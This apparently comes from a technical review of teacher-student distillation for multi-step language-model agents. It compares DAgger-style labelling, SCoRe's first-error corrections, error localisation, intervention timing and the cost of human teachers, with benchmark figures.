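Training on the student's turns as well as the teacher's removed nearly all the benefit. The student scored 31.2% before this training, 40.0% after training on the best mixture of data without its own turns, and 31.8% with them. Including them made no difference for a 7-billion-parameter student. BlenDAgger also found that training on the policy's own steps was harmful in real-robot trials, whereas Pixel-UMI found it useful.

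A run that passes the tests can still be a bad example. Some successful runs contained long loops in which the model read file after file or repeated the same command. Removing 45 of these runs, under 4% of the corrected runs, raised the result from 36.4% to 40.0%.

### Correcting only the first error

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs*, argue that labelling every step is a poor fit for agents. Many actions can be judged only later, when a tool returns its output or the task ends. DAgger also treats every label as correct, although the teacher makes mistakes. A single teacher action cannot be checked against a final result, as Lauffer and colleagues also point out.

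In their method, SCoRe, the teacher waits until the run is over:

1. The student learns the basics from the teacher's full runs on about 20% of the tasks.
2. It then attempts new tasks alone, and the teacher reviews each finished run.
3. If the answer is wrong, the teacher finds the earliest wrong step and replaces only that step.
4. The student continues from the corrected step. If it fails again, the teacher corrects the next error, with a limit of five attempts.
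5. If the student reaches the right answer, the corrected run becomes training data.

In one geometry problem, the student calculated an angle of 135 degrees but assigned it to the wrong corner of a triangle. The teacher replaced that step with the correct angle, 22.5 degrees, and the student worked out the rest by itself.

After fine-tuning on such runs, the student practises with reinforcement learning, starting just before its original error. A correct final answer earns the largest reward. If the answer is wrong, the student gets 0.5 for matching the teacher's correction or 0.1 for a valid step that avoids the original mistake.

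The table shows average scores. The teacher had 72 billion parameters, except in on-policy distillation, where it was a newer model with 32 billion.

| Method | Eight maths and factual benchmarks, 7B student | Four web-search benchmarks, 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 43.0 | 22.8 |
| Behaviour cloning, then GRPO | 48.2 | 22.2 |
| On-policy distillation | – | 24.2 |
| SCoRe, fine-tuning only | 46.1 | 25.4 |
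| SCoRe with reinforcement learning | 52.3 | 30.5 |
| The 72B teacher itself | 51.1 | 27.3 |

Training on the corrected runs beat behaviour cloning by about 3 points in both columns. Reinforcement learning added 5 to 6 more, about two thirds of SCoRe's total gain. Lyu and colleagues prove that errors grow in proportion to T rather than T². Like the uTε bound, the proof assumes a small error rate on the student's own states, and it counts wrong steps, so it doesn't cover a single mistake that ruins the whole task.

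Most tasks needed only one correction, and very few needed two or more. When one was enough, it took an average of 811 tokens on maths tasks and 1,260 on search tasks, including the tokens the teacher read. When the student needed two, the averages were 1,275 on maths tasks and 2,046 on search tasks. These figures exclude reviews of runs that needed no correction.

SCoRe also depends on an answer key. The teacher sees the true answer when it looks for the error, so its correction can contain information the student had no way of finding. In one example from the paper, the student had to name the award that the performer of "Smoke on the Water" earned. It found that members of Deep Purple had won an Ivor Novello Award and answered with that. The answer key listed the Rock and Roll Hall of Fame, so the teacher replaced the student's answer with a search for the band's induction. The student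 then gave the expected answer and the correction passed the check, although nothing in the earlier search results favoured the Hall of Fame. The all-knowing booking program in the clinic experiment caused a similar problem.

Finding the first error is also much harder in long runs. *FALAT* (2026) presents a method for finding the decisive error, the one whose correction would have made the run succeed. The method picked the right step 46.0% of the time on one set of failed runs and 29.1% on a harder set. On other long runs, *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) found that just asking GPT-4o or GPT-5.1 worked only 2% to 4% of the time, while a more structured method worked 28% to 31% of the time. Newer models may do better. SCoRe's check on the final answer filters out many bad corrections, but the teacher still uses tokens on them.

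Lyu and colleagues didn't compare SCoRe with DAgger, and the two methods' results come from different kinds of task. Runs in SCoRe's reinforcement learning and tests had at most eight steps. Labelling eight steps takes eight calls to the teacher, while finding and replacing one error takes about two, so the reduction is modest. In a software task with up to 100 turns, correcting one error could avoid far more calls, but the teacher is also more likely to pick the wrong step.

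*SteerDistill* (2026) makes the error easier to find by comparing the student's run with a reference run. At the first turn where they diverge, the teacher writes a hint, and the student produces the new action itself. The system accepts the action only if it has the same effect as the reference action.

### Bad labels and badly timed help

Wrong answers from a language model can make a controller worse. In *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models*, Zhong, Misra and colleagues (2024) tested two ways of using 100,000 output tokens from GPT-4. In one, GPT-4 labelled the student's states with actions. Success fell from 62.6% to 56.0% on simulated household tasks and from 45.8% to 39.0% on simulated science experiments, and hardly changed on street navigation.

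For the same number of output tokens, GPT-4 could instead judge which of the student's actions had been productive. A small model learned to make these judgements, and the student then copied only the actions that this model judged productive. This improved success on all three benchmarks by 1 to 2 points. GPT-4's judgements were useful even though it solved only 1% to 3% of the tasks by itself. A current model would probably act much better, and a team can easily check this by having the model attempt some of the tasks before it labels anything.

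Even a capable teacher may give worse labels after the student has made several mistakes, because the history no longer looks like the teacher's own runs. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) reduces this problem by mixing in teacher turns and gradually phasing them out. On average, success rates were 25.5% higher in relative terms than with on-policy distillation alone.

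Which action the teacher replaces also matters. In *UOPD*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a teacher replace one of the student's actions per run in a text-based household simulator, without further training. The student succeeded about 14% of the time alone, 16% when the teacher replaced a random action, and 26% when the teacher replaced an action in which the student had low confidence.

They then used this signal during training, reducing the teacher's share of turns from 30% to 5%. On a simulated shopping task, the student scored 82.4, compared with 77.3 when the teacher stepped in equally often but at random turns. When the teacher's share fell only from 50% to 30%, the score was 69.9, so more help made the student worse. However, the teacher has to evaluate every action to decide when to step in, so a person in that role would have to watch the whole run.

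### Human teachers

The findings about where to put supervision could plausibly apply to human teachers. Corrections on the learner's own runs worked best alongside full demonstrations, as they did for WARM-STAGGER. Handing control back after one correction is also useful, because the learner's success or failure shows whether that correction was enough.

SCoRe's review of finished runs is harder to copy on a robot. Software can restore the state just before the first error, but once a robot has dropped a glass, nobody can return to the moment before its grip slipped. The person has to either step in without knowing how the run would have ended or set up the scene again, as the operators did in the Mulligan experiment.

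The teacher gave far more answers than most teams could ask of people. If the 2,560 DAgger runs lasted 40 turns each, the teacher wrote about 100,000 labels. A programmer who took a minute to read each history and write the next command would need about 1,700 hours. In SCoRe, the teacher corrects only the first error in each run, but fine-tuning and reinforcement learning still used about 21,000 runs that the teacher had reviewed. At five minutes per run, a person would need about 1,750 hours.

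A model also doesn't get tired, slow down or lose concentration as people do, and it can label all the turns of a finished run in parallel, as *Step-Level On-Policy Distillation* (2026) does. People's answers vary, as the Berkeley students' labels did. A model's answers may be more consistent, but its mistakes are more consistent too, so collecting more labels from the same teacher won't average them out. A person who sees the learner fail repeatedly in the same way can change their advice.
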